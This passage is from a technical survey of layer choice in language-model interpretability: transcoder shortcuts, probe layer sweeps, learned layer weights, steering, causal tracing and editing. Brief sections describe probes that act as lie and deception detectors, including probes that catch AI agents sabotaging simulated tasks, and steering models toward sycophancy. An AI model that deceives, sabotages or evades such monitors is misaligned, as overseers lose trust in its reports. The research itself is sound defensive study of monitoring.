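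Lange and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts in real language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, an imbalance that separate transcoders didn't show. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the contributions from separate transcoders built up evenly with depth.

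Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that such a strong imbalance isn't inevitable. Their CLT for Qwen3 8B used the most features in a middle layer. But layer 3 still had 13.8 active features, although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layers had very few. Like Lange and colleagues, they attribute this to early features being able to write to later layers with little extra penalty.

The two kinds of transcoder can support different accounts of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell", as in the MIT software licence. Separate transcoders showed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs helping to produce the answer. The CLT showed mainly direct links from the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text. When the team suppressed the verb feature, the model shifted from "sell" to "selling", and the same intervention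 changed verb forms in an invented licence. The feature therefore affects more than text the model could have memorised, though this doesn't prove that every step in the separate transcoders' graph is right.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and that shortcuts may be harder to learn when there are far more than 16 possible inputs. A commenter on their post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The team replied that two different procedures can give the same answer to every input, as different methods of multiplication do. The commenter's standard may be enough for forecasting behaviour, but it isn't enough for checking whether a model carried out the intermediate steps of a calculation.

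Common quality scores for attribution graphs can't show whether a CLT uses shortcuts. They measure how much influence passes through features instead of error terms, so the toy CLT, which has no errors, would score perfectly. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but a CLT full of shortcuts could score just as high.

Changing features and observing the effects is a better test. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the version with the CLT and fixed attention. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long-range links therefore most need checking, and they also give a CLT the most room to skip steps.

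Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each decoder vector separately, as in the crosscoder loss above. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also make training take less compute.

One recommended test for a particular graph is to block the information that passes between the two layers. If the layers are building the same feature in parallel, the model's behaviour should persist. If the behaviour fails, the later layer depends on the earlier one's result, and the graph should show two steps.

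## Choosing a layer for a probe, or weighting several

Dictionaries of features describe many things at once, but researchers often want to read just one, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. They can use a probe for this, but they have to choose which layer it reads. The usual method, a layer sweep, is to train the same probe at every layer, score each one and keep the best. This makes the chosen layer look better than it is, and the best layer changes with the task, the token and the data. Reading several layers avoids the choice, but it often helps less than published comparisons suggest.

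### Why the best score in a sweep is too high

Suppose a model has 32 layers, a probe at any of them has a true accuracy of 0.70, and a researcher tests every probe on the same 200 items. By chance alone, each measured accuracy varies around 0.70 with a standard deviation of:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032

If probes on all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 0.70, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.032, some layers will still score higher than others by chance. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score should be about 0.70 + 2.07 × 0.032, or 0.77. The extra seven points are noise, and the layer with that score is no better than the other 31.

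In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and an item that is hard at layer 15 is usually hard at layer 16. If every pair of layers has the same error correlation ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best score should be about 0.73. Using more test items also reduces the excess. With 2,000 items and independent errors, the best score should be about 0.72.

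The remedy is to train the probes on one set of data, choose the layer on a second and report the score on a third. When labelled data are scarce, nested cross-validation is an alternative. An outer loop sets aside one part of the data for the final score, and an inner loop chooses the layer using the rest. The procedure repeats until every part has served as the test set.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used this check on probes that separate factual from hallucinated answers. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using nested cross-validation, they found that selection had inflated their scores by at most 0.010. They call this negligible, and it is small for datasets of 4,000 to 20,000 examples, but some of the differences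 between the methods they compare are smaller.

Other recent studies vary in how strictly they separate the choice of layer from the test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer for its probe by cross-validation within the training data, so the choice can't bias the results on its evaluation sets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) takes the layer with the highest validation score, but considers only layers whose probes also reach statistical significance on the test set. Each dataset's test data therefore influence the choice of layer for that dataset, but the paper's transfer tests use other datasets.

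Even a properly run sweep may not single out one layer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a peak at layer 23 in both Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, with AUROCs of 0.726 and 0.712. But the confidence interval at the peak overlaps those of most neighbouring layers, and the paper describes a broad plateau. Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide because every layer is tested on the same items. An interval for the difference between two layers, computed item by item, is more sensitive.

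### Is the best layer about two-thirds of the way through?

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues propose a general rule in *Correctness Is a Direction* (October 2026). They took fifty science questions from ARC-Challenge, added an answer after each question, and recorded the vector at the last token. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the vectors for correct and wrong answers to get a direction. To answer a new question, they picked the option whose vector had the largest dot product with that direction. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this was right 45 to 80% of the time, compared with 35 to 48% for picking the option the model gave the highest probability.

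They report that the best depth was 65% in two models, 70% in two more and 60% in Llama 3.2 1B, and describe 65 to 70% as universally optimal. But the shallowest depth they tested was 60%, so the sweep can show that 65 to 70% is better than 80 or 90%, but not that it is better than 40 or 50%.

Within the tested range, the evidence for a peak is uneven:

- **Qwen 2.5 7B** has a clear one. Accuracy on the validation questions was 82.5% at a depth of 70% and 75.2% at the settings on either side.
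- **Gemma 2 2B** is nearly flat, with 62 to 68% accuracy at every depth in the full sweep. With 500 test questions, the standard error is about 2 points.
- **Llama 3.1 8B** scored 56.0% at a depth of 65% and 55.6% at 60%. If the validation set was a fifth of the 1,172 ARC questions, that is a difference of one question.
- **Llama 3.2 1B** has its reported optimum at the edge of the grid, so the real one could be shallower. Yet in the full sweep it did better at 75% depth than at 60%, with 53.2% accuracy against 44.2%.

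Other studies of Llama 3.1 8B found the best layer in the range the grid leaves out. Lee and colleagues found it at layer 14 of 32, a depth of 44%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) chose layer 12, where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), accuracy peaked at layer 14 on simple statements and at layer 16 on statements containing "and" or "or". These studies use different tasks, so Armstrong and colleagues could still be right about science questions, but the rule isn't universal.

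The Qwen models fit it better. Lee and colleagues' best layer in Qwen 2.5 7B was 18 of 28, which is about 64% of the way through the model, as is layer 23 of 36 in the two Qwen3 models. The best depth may therefore differ between model families as well as between tasks.

Sometimes a probe's depth hardly matters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses probes on pairs of models to detect false claims that both accept. It compares the final layer with layers at 50% and 75% depth in 36 pairs. Only one of twelve comparisons had a 95% interval that excluded zero, a gain of 0.024 in AUROC at 50% depth. With twelve independent comparisons and no real differences, at least one interval would exclude zero 46% of the time, so the gain is weak evidence for the middle layers.

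### How the best layer moves

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows the effect of the task most clearly. The paper probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B for the truth of statements of increasing difficulty. For simple facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12, and probes worked well only in much deeper layers.

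Tests with counting statements showed that the layer where a probe works depends more on the steps a task requires than on its wording. Probes worked in late layers on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. When the list had only two cities, probes worked in early layers. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can then check two separate facts without counting.

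A probe can also score high on one task after learning the wrong feature. Probes trained on simple facts at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This could happen if the probes detected whether the city and country belong together, which makes an ordinary statement true but a negated one false. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both ordinary and negated statements. In a sweep on simple facts alone, layer 4 would score about as high as layer 16.

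The team traced this change by splitting the variance related to truth into two directions. One reverses its meaning when a statement contains "not", and the other doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of this variance and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. Earlier researchers had studied layer 12 and concluded that truth needs a two-dimensional description. Poulis and colleagues argue that those researchers were looking at the model halfway through a transition.

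Whether a probe works at a given layer can also depend on the prompt. When the team put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones, and the original probes failed badly at some layers. A layer that works for one prompt therefore needs to be retested on another.

The best layer for a probe also depends on which token it reads. A probe at the last token can find information from earlier tokens only after attention has moved it there, so it may need a deeper layer than a probe at the relevant word. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* accordingly selects layers separately for probes that read a true-or-false evaluation token and for those that read the end of the sequence.

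Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a probe and the data it is later used on, is a harder problem because ordinary validation doesn't detect it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several published lie detectors on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. For each probe, they chose the earliest layer with the highest validation score. This was near the middle for most probes, but it was layer 4 for one and layer 5 for another.

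One of these two probes is trained on identical facts that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. It can separate the two groups by recognising the instruction, which is probably easy to read in an early layer. The validation examples contain the same instructions, so a probe that does this could still score well on them. The team instead used a separate role-play dataset to choose the layers for both probes, which gave layers 22 and 36.

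For the probe trained on instructions, the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of layer. At the deeper layer, layer 22, it had an AUROC of 0.862 when true answers came from a normal assistant and false ones from characters such as a flat-earther. When both answers followed the same character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, below chance. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included prompts ordering the model to answer wrongly, so that obeying and telling the truth were no longer the same. This probe scored 0.976 on the same-character test.

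### Learning a weight for each layer

Instead of choosing one layer, a researcher can let training decide how much of each to use. Matthew Peters and colleagues made this popular in 2018 with ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. If hₗ is a token's vector at layer l, the classifier receives:

h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

The weights sₗ come from a softmax over trainable numbers, so they are positive and add up to one. The scale γ is also trainable. The language model stays fixed, and each task has its own learned weights.

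In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick used these weights to study BERT in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They summarised each task by a centre of gravity, the average layer index weighted by s:

centre of gravity = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + … + L·s_L

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" reported that the information for different tasks appeared in roughly the order of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, then syntax, then the roles of words in a sentence, and finally coreference (which words refer to the same thing). But the tasks' centres of gravity, meaning the average layer number under the probe's learned weights, were close together. In the 24-layer version of BERT, they ranged from about 12 for parts of speech to about 16 for coreference, and equal weights would give 12.

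They therefore also used a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the gain in score from adding that layer. If a score is 80 with the embeddings alone, 90 with layer 1 added and 92 with layer 2, the result is (1 × 10 + 2 × 2) / 12, or about 1.2. The tasks were more spread out on this measure, from about layer 3 for parts of speech to between layers 9 and 10 for coreference.

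In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence and concluded that it doesn't firmly support such a clean separation. Their own probe, which also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, revealed stronger regularities than the order of the layers. BERT's layers may still differ in the linguistic information they make easy to read, but a single average depth per task summarizes those differences poorly.

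### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

The size of a layer's vectors matters as much as its weight. If layer 5 has vectors of norm 1 and layer 25 has vectors of norm 10, layer 25 contributes ten times as much when their weights are equal. The residual stream's growth with depth produces this imbalance, and massive activations can make it far worse if the researcher averages over all tokens, including BOS. Rescaling every layer to the same typical norm removes the imbalance in size.

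Rescaling doesn't help when two layers carry nearly the same information. If layers 10 and 14 had identical vectors, training could split a total weight of 0.6 between them in any way without changing the mixture. The centre of gravity could move by up to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 layers, more than half the distance between the first and last tasks in Tenney and colleagues' ordering. Real layers aren't identical, but the more similar they are, the more the weights depend on random initialisation and details of training.

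The residual stream adds another complication. In a pre-norm model, each layer's vector contains the writes of all earlier layers. If wₖ is the write of layer k, the mixture without γ is:

h₀ + (s₁ + … + s_L) w₁ + (s₂ + … + s_L) w₂ + … + s_L w_L

If each of four layers has a weight of 0.25, the first layer's write gets a total weight of 1, because it remains in the residual stream at all four layers. The later layers' writes get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Because the weights are positive, a later write can't get more weight than an earlier one.

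A researcher can test whether a layer matters to the mixture by leaving it out, retraining the weights and measuring how much accuracy drops on held-out data. If neighbouring layers compensate for the missing one, leaving out the whole group shows what they contribute together.

### One layer compared with several

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of using the layers on the same vectors, across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Their own method, LayerMix, trains a separate probe at each of the five layers that do best in cross-validation and averages their predictions.

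| What the detector reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaging the predictions | 0.944 |
| Five best layers, averaging the predictions (LayerMix) | 0.954 |
| Layers combined by learned attention (CLAP) | 0.928 |

Using the best layer instead of the last one raised the score by 0.034, and using five layers added only another 0.002. However, the best single layer was picked using the test results, whereas LayerMix chose its layers without seeing the test data. LayerMix is therefore more useful as a safe way to avoid choosing a layer than as a way to detect more hallucinations. It takes only about 35 seconds to score the layers and train the probes on 5,000 examples. The middle layer scored only 0.013 lower and requires no sweep.

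CLAP's low score is somewhat hard to interpret, because the team trained it on two-thirds of the data in each round and the other methods on four-fifths. All the scores are for answers supplied with the datasets. In a small pilot with answers that Qwen 2.5 7B generated, the direction learned from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than chance.

*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) reports much larger gains. The method averages each layer's vectors over all tokens and treats each layer as a node in a graph. A small neural network passes messages between connected nodes, then pools the nodes into one vector. One version connects every layer to every other, while the Cayley-Encoder gives each layer four connections, arranged to keep all paths short. The table gives the mean accuracy over four models and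 five classification tasks, such as recognising emotions or the purpose of a bank customer's message.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Added parameters, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 55.2% | none |
| Learned weights, as in ELMo | 56.0% | 33 |
| Best single layer | 62.7% | none |
| MLP on the last layer | 79.8% | 1.18 million |
| Same network for each layer, then pooling | 82.1% | 1.18 million |
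| Attention over layers | 82.8% | 3.3 million |
| Graph with all layers connected | 87.7% | 1.18 million |
| Cayley-Encoder | 87.9% | 1.18 million |

The Cayley-Encoder beats the best single layer by 25 points, but most of this gain may not come from combining layers. An MLP on the last layer scored almost 25 points higher than the last layer alone. The comparison lacks an MLP on the best layer, which could close part of the remaining 8-point gap. Each result also comes from a single training run.

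Tests of sentence similarity give better evidence for combining layers. In these tests, the Cayley-Encoder scored 2 to 9 points higher than the best single layer on the main benchmark, while an MLP on the last layer did not consistently help.

Combining layers with learned weights scored lower than using the best single layer in all 20 classification comparisons. A mixture can copy the best layer by giving it nearly all the weight, so a limit of the method can't explain the gap. Either training failed to find good weights, perhaps because the layers' vectors differed so much in size, or the way the team selected the best layer inflated its score.

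Ulanovski and colleagues also shuffled which layer went to which node in the trained graph, and accuracy barely changed. They conclude that a layer's identity isn't a useful signal. But the network may be able to recognise a layer from its vector, so the shuffle doesn't show that the layers hold the same information. For some tasks, reading more tokens helped more than any choice of layers. When the Cayley-Encoder read every token instead of their average, its accuracy on emotions in Gemma 2 2B rose from 69.6% to 89.7%.

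Concatenation joins the vectors of several layers end to end, which keeps all their information but makes the probe's input larger. Five layers of 4,096 dimensions give a probe 20,480 inputs, often more than there are labelled examples. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested concatenation in a safety monitor. Going from one layer to three raised its AUROC for hallucinations from 0.775 to 0.796, and eight layers gave 0.799. Detection of unsafe text hardly changed. The developers chose three layers because further ones mainly added memory use and delay. However, the single layer was the last one, so some of the gain may come from adding a better layer, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

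Batra and colleagues reduce the number of inputs by choosing layers that add something new rather than nearly copying others. Their method starts with the layer that best predicts the labels while spreading its variance evenly over many directions. It then removes from every other layer whatever the chosen layer already explains, adds the layer that best predicts the remaining error, and repeats. The selection takes one pass over a small labelled sample.

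The most elaborate probes combine information across both layers and tokens. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained deception detectors on about 153,000 transcripts, using six layers between 30% and 90% of each model's depth. Their simplest detector averages linear probes from separate layers at one token. Their most complex one, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers. Their best probes detected sabotage by AI agents in simulated tasks with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

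These results show that probes over several layers can compete with monitors that use much more compute. They don't show how much the extra layers contribute, because the axial probe also uses more tokens and has more parameters than the averaged linear probes. Measuring that contribution would require a comparison with the same probe given the same tokens from only its best single layer, with that layer chosen on separate data.

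## Choosing the layer at which to steer or edit a model

Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, and edit it by rewriting a layer's weights. The layer where a probe reads a concept best isn't necessarily the best one to change. A change at the last layer can't affect what other layers compute, and a change at a very early layer may come before the model has computed the concept. The best layer should therefore be somewhere in between.

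### Steering by adding a vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made chat models more or less sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with the user. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a multiple-choice question in which the user states an opinion and one of two answers agrees with it. Make two copies, one ending in the letter of the agreeing answer and one ending in the other letter.
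2. Run both copies and record the residual stream at the answer letter after layer l. Subtract the second vector from the first.
3. Average these differences over many questions to get the steering vector vₗ.
4. While the model answers a new question, add the vector at layer l to every token after the prompt:

h ← h + αvₗ

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. When a user proposed eating only dessert, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with α = 2 and advised against it with α = −2.

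In tests of every layer for seven traits, steering worked best around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. The best layer was chosen using the test questions themselves, which exaggerates its effect, but all seven traits peaked at similar layers, so the peak is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect varied much more between traits. At layer 13 of the 13B model, the corrigibility vector (for accepting correction) raised the probability of the answer matching the trait from 0.57 to 0.83, but the sycophancy vector lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

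In the 7B model, activations for refusing and complying began to form separate groups at layer 10, three layers before layer 13, where steering worked best. Vectors taken from layer 13 also worked when added at earlier layers, sometimes better than at layer 13 itself, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. So the concept has to be present at the layer the vector comes from, but not necessarily at the layer where it is added, because the residual stream carries the vector forward. The drop around layer 17 limits how late the vector can be added.

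*Selective Steering* (2026) chooses layers by how well they separate two groups of examples. This method may select layers that are too deep for steering to work, because the groups may still be easy to separate there.

### Matching the strength to the layer

The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a fixed steering coefficient α tends to have less effect at later layers. Panickssery and colleagues used the same α at every layer and acknowledge that this could have skewed their choice of layer.

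Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, scaled the vector to each layer:

h ← h + ασₗv̂ₗ

Here v̂ₗ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, and σₗ is the standard deviation of the example activations in that direction. If σₗ is 2 at layer 10 and 8 at layer 25, setting α = 3 adds a vector of length 6 at layer 10 and 24 at layer 25.

They tried six steering strengths at every layer of three models. Very strong steering can break a model, so they discarded settings where the total probability of the two answer letters fell below half its usual value. They then chose the layer where steering produced the widest range of sycophancy. This was layer 15 of 36 in SmolLM3 3B, 13 of 32 in OLMo 3 7B and 12 of 32 in Tülu 3 8B. These depths, 38 to 42%, are close to the 35 to 41% in the Llama 2 models, so the constant α probably didn't distort the earlier result much.

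The chosen layers worked less consistently when the models wrote full answers. A language model rated the sycophancy of answers to 20 open-ended prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering with α = 3 raised the average rating from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo. Steering at layer 15 of OLMo produced a larger increase, but the rule about answer letters had excluded that layer. Researchers who want to steer written answers should therefore test the layer on written answers too.

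### Searching for layers, and combining them

Testing every steering strength at every layer takes many runs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first scans all layers at strengths α = 1 and −1, then tries more strengths in a window of nine layers around the best one. In a 32-layer model, this takes about half as many runs as the full search, but it would miss a layer outside the window that needs stronger steering. *TopoSteer* (2026) avoids steering trials by scoring each layer on the geometry of the differences between paired activations, then steers at the highest-scoring layers. A few outliers can inflate its measure, so it also reports how much of the total comes from the largest gap.

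The best layer may also vary from prompt to prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured how steeply a model's preference for the target answer rose with the steering strength α, across 13 traits. Using the best layer for each prompt instead of one layer per trait increased this slope by 55% in Llama 2 7B and 86% in Qwen 1.5 14B. These figures are upper limits because they assume the best layer for every prompt is already known. A small network that predicted the layer from the prompt achieved smaller but still useful gains of 19% and 12%. Predicting the layer this way also improved steering in Qwen3 32B.

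Steering at two or three layers had mixed results. Two layers worked best on multiple-choice questions with the contrastive vectors, but one layer was better with vectors that a network generated for each prompt. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that chooses which layers to steer, and how many, for each prompt. It notes that the layers that work best individually may not work best together. One reason is that the residual stream carries the vector added at the first steered layer into the second. If the two vectors point the same way, using both is much like using one at greater strength. A fair comparison would therefore also include stronger steering at a single layer.

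### Causal tracing

Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector, while editing a fact means changing the model's weights. To decide which weights to change, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. **Clean run.** Run the prompt normally, record every activation and note the probability of "Seattle".
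2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** Keep the noise, but replace the stream at one token and one layer with its clean value. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure how far the probability recovers.
4. Repeat the third step for every token and layer.

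The recovery is called the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer, restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

If the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the indirect effect is 0.4, or half of the 0.8 lost to the noise.

The team tested the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When the team held the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the final token.

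They tested this with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k is the MLP's neuron activations at the subject's last token. ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that the key returns this value:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

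Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other memories.

Edits at layer 18 carried over best to reworded prompts, and that layer is close to layer 15, where the effect in causal tracing was largest. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

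In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for individual facts instead of comparing averages. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already got right. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

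The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because the last layer is different. That left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other measures, such as success on reworded prompts, and for other editing methods.

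Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the tasks and methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Although this left much of the variance unexplained, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, as in tracing itself.

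Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. This fits a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, the traces of individual facts shouldn't predict where to edit, even if the average trace correctly identifies the middle MLPs. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token as important, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

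The study covered only short English facts and two models, the larger of which was GPT-J. Wang and Veitch (2025) later found a similar problem with a different behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. When they added simple steering vectors, the heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than random heads. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as training all the layers. They also edited single heads alone. Of 24 picked at random, five worked this well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

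A successful edit is therefore only weak evidence that the model normally uses that location for the behaviour. Location still had some effect, since edits to the other 19 heads worked less well. Probe accuracy also helped in choosing where to apply simple steering vectors, but not where to make optimised edits.

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used it to pick the first MLP of a two-layer toy model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, but also edited the same 1,000 facts in eight bands of layers and compared the results. Given Hase and colleagues' findings, comparing edits is a better basis for choosing layers than tracing.

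### Fine-tuning layers by their supposed function

Two 2026 studies use ideas about what layers do to decide which ones to fine-tune. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) taught Llama 2 7B Javanese and Sundanese, training only some of its 32 layers at a time. For translation into the new language, training the last ten layers gave high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no improvement. For translation out of the new language, the front layers mattered and the rear ones hardly helped. They conclude that front layers handle comprehension and rear layers handle generation. Training only the first four and last four layers came within 2 to 3% of full fine-tuning.

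Moving the two groups of four layers towards the middle, while keeping the total at eight, made word translation worse with each step. With the eight central layers, it was about as poor as without training. This shows that the position of the layers matters as well as their number.

The opposite results for the two directions of translation are good evidence that the front and rear layers have different roles. But the front-layer runs also trained the embedding table, and the rear-layer runs the unembedding matrix, so those matrices may account for part of the difference. The success of the outer layers is, on its own, weaker evidence about function, because choosing layers by Fisher information worked about as well and requires no theory of what the layers do. Fisher information measures how strongly small weight changes affect the predictions.

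*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) divides a model into "conceptualization", "reasoning" and "textualization" layers. It compares the vectors for the same question in two languages, which become more alike in the early layers, stay similar through the middle and diverge near the end. It also splits the reasoning layers into "active" and "idle" ones, calling a layer idle if the residual stream before and after it has a cosine similarity above 0.94. That threshold is too low to show that a layer is idle, because the stream's accumulation alone can produce similarities this high.

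To find the stage that limits performance on a task, they store one stage's weights at lower precision and measure how much accuracy drops, then do the reverse. They fine-tune only the stage that seems to matter most. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on ProofWriter (a logic dataset) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

| Layers fine-tuned | ProofWriter | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 50.0% |
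| Conceptualization (first 2) | 37.3% | 74.0% |
| Active reasoning (18 for ProofWriter, 20 for GSM8K) | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| Idle reasoning (10 for ProofWriter, 8 for GSM8K) | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Textualization (last 2) | 46.4% | 56.5% |
| All 32 | 56.1% | 67.8% |

The winning stage on ProofWriter has 18 layers and two of its rivals have only two, so the result is weaker support for the label "reasoning" than it seems. The same problem affects most of the study, because the method chose the active reasoning layers in seven of eight combinations of model and task, and they always made up more than half the model. In several cases, tuning them did only slightly better than tuning every layer. Every kind of fine-tuning lowered Qwen2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, and tuning the chosen layers lowered it from 78.9% to 75.8%.

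For Llama 3 on GSM8K, tuning only the first two layers beat tuning all 32. It also beat tuning the last two by 17 points, so the number of layers tuned can't explain the gain. This doesn't establish that understanding the question was the bottleneck, because changing the first two layers also changes the input to the other 30, and the gain could come from altered reasoning in those later layers. The precision test was ambiguous too. Accuracy fell most when the active reasoning layers lost precision, and keeping the first two layers precise helped barely more than keeping the last two precise (63.4% against 63.3%).

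Both studies support choosing layers carefully, but only the translation results are much evidence for the functional labels. A better test of the three stages would tune blocks of equal size at every depth, on tasks that differ mainly in how much comprehension, reasoning or writing they require, and check whether the best block changes with the task as the labels predict.

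## Sampling layers when building interpretability datasets

Researchers who want to describe a whole model may build a dataset of its attention heads, neurons, features, activation vectors, or the attention patterns that heads produce on particular texts. Collecting every item is often impractical, so they have to choose how to sample across layers. Because layers differ, a sample that favours some of them can misrepresent the model.

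### Five ways to sample

| Design | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every item in every layer | Averages over the whole model | Cost |
| Uniform draw from all items | The same, at lower cost | A small sample can miss whole layers |
| Stratified draw, with a set number from each layer or band of layers | Comparing layers | Uneven numbers need weights |
| Fixed relative depths, such as 25, 50 and 75% | Comparing models, or limiting the amount of data | No information about the layers in between |
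| Extreme cases on some measure | Finding clear examples | Can't show how common the examples are |

A uniform draw gives every item the same chance of selection, so its averages are unbiased, but a small sample covers the layers unevenly. If a researcher draws 24 heads at random from a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, about eight layers will contribute none. Taking one head from each layer ensures that every layer is represented.

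Separate dictionaries for each layer contain copies of the same feature, so drawing uniformly from them over-represents features that last for many layers. In Lindsey and colleagues' motivating example for crosscoders, three distinct features appear as 13 copies, ten of which belong to the two longest-lasting features. A uniform draw would pick one of those two 77% of the time, although they are only two-thirds of the distinct features. A crosscoder removes the copies, but its features span several layers, so stratifying by layer requires a rule for assigning each feature to one layer, such as the layer where its decoder norm is largest.

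### Correcting an uneven sample

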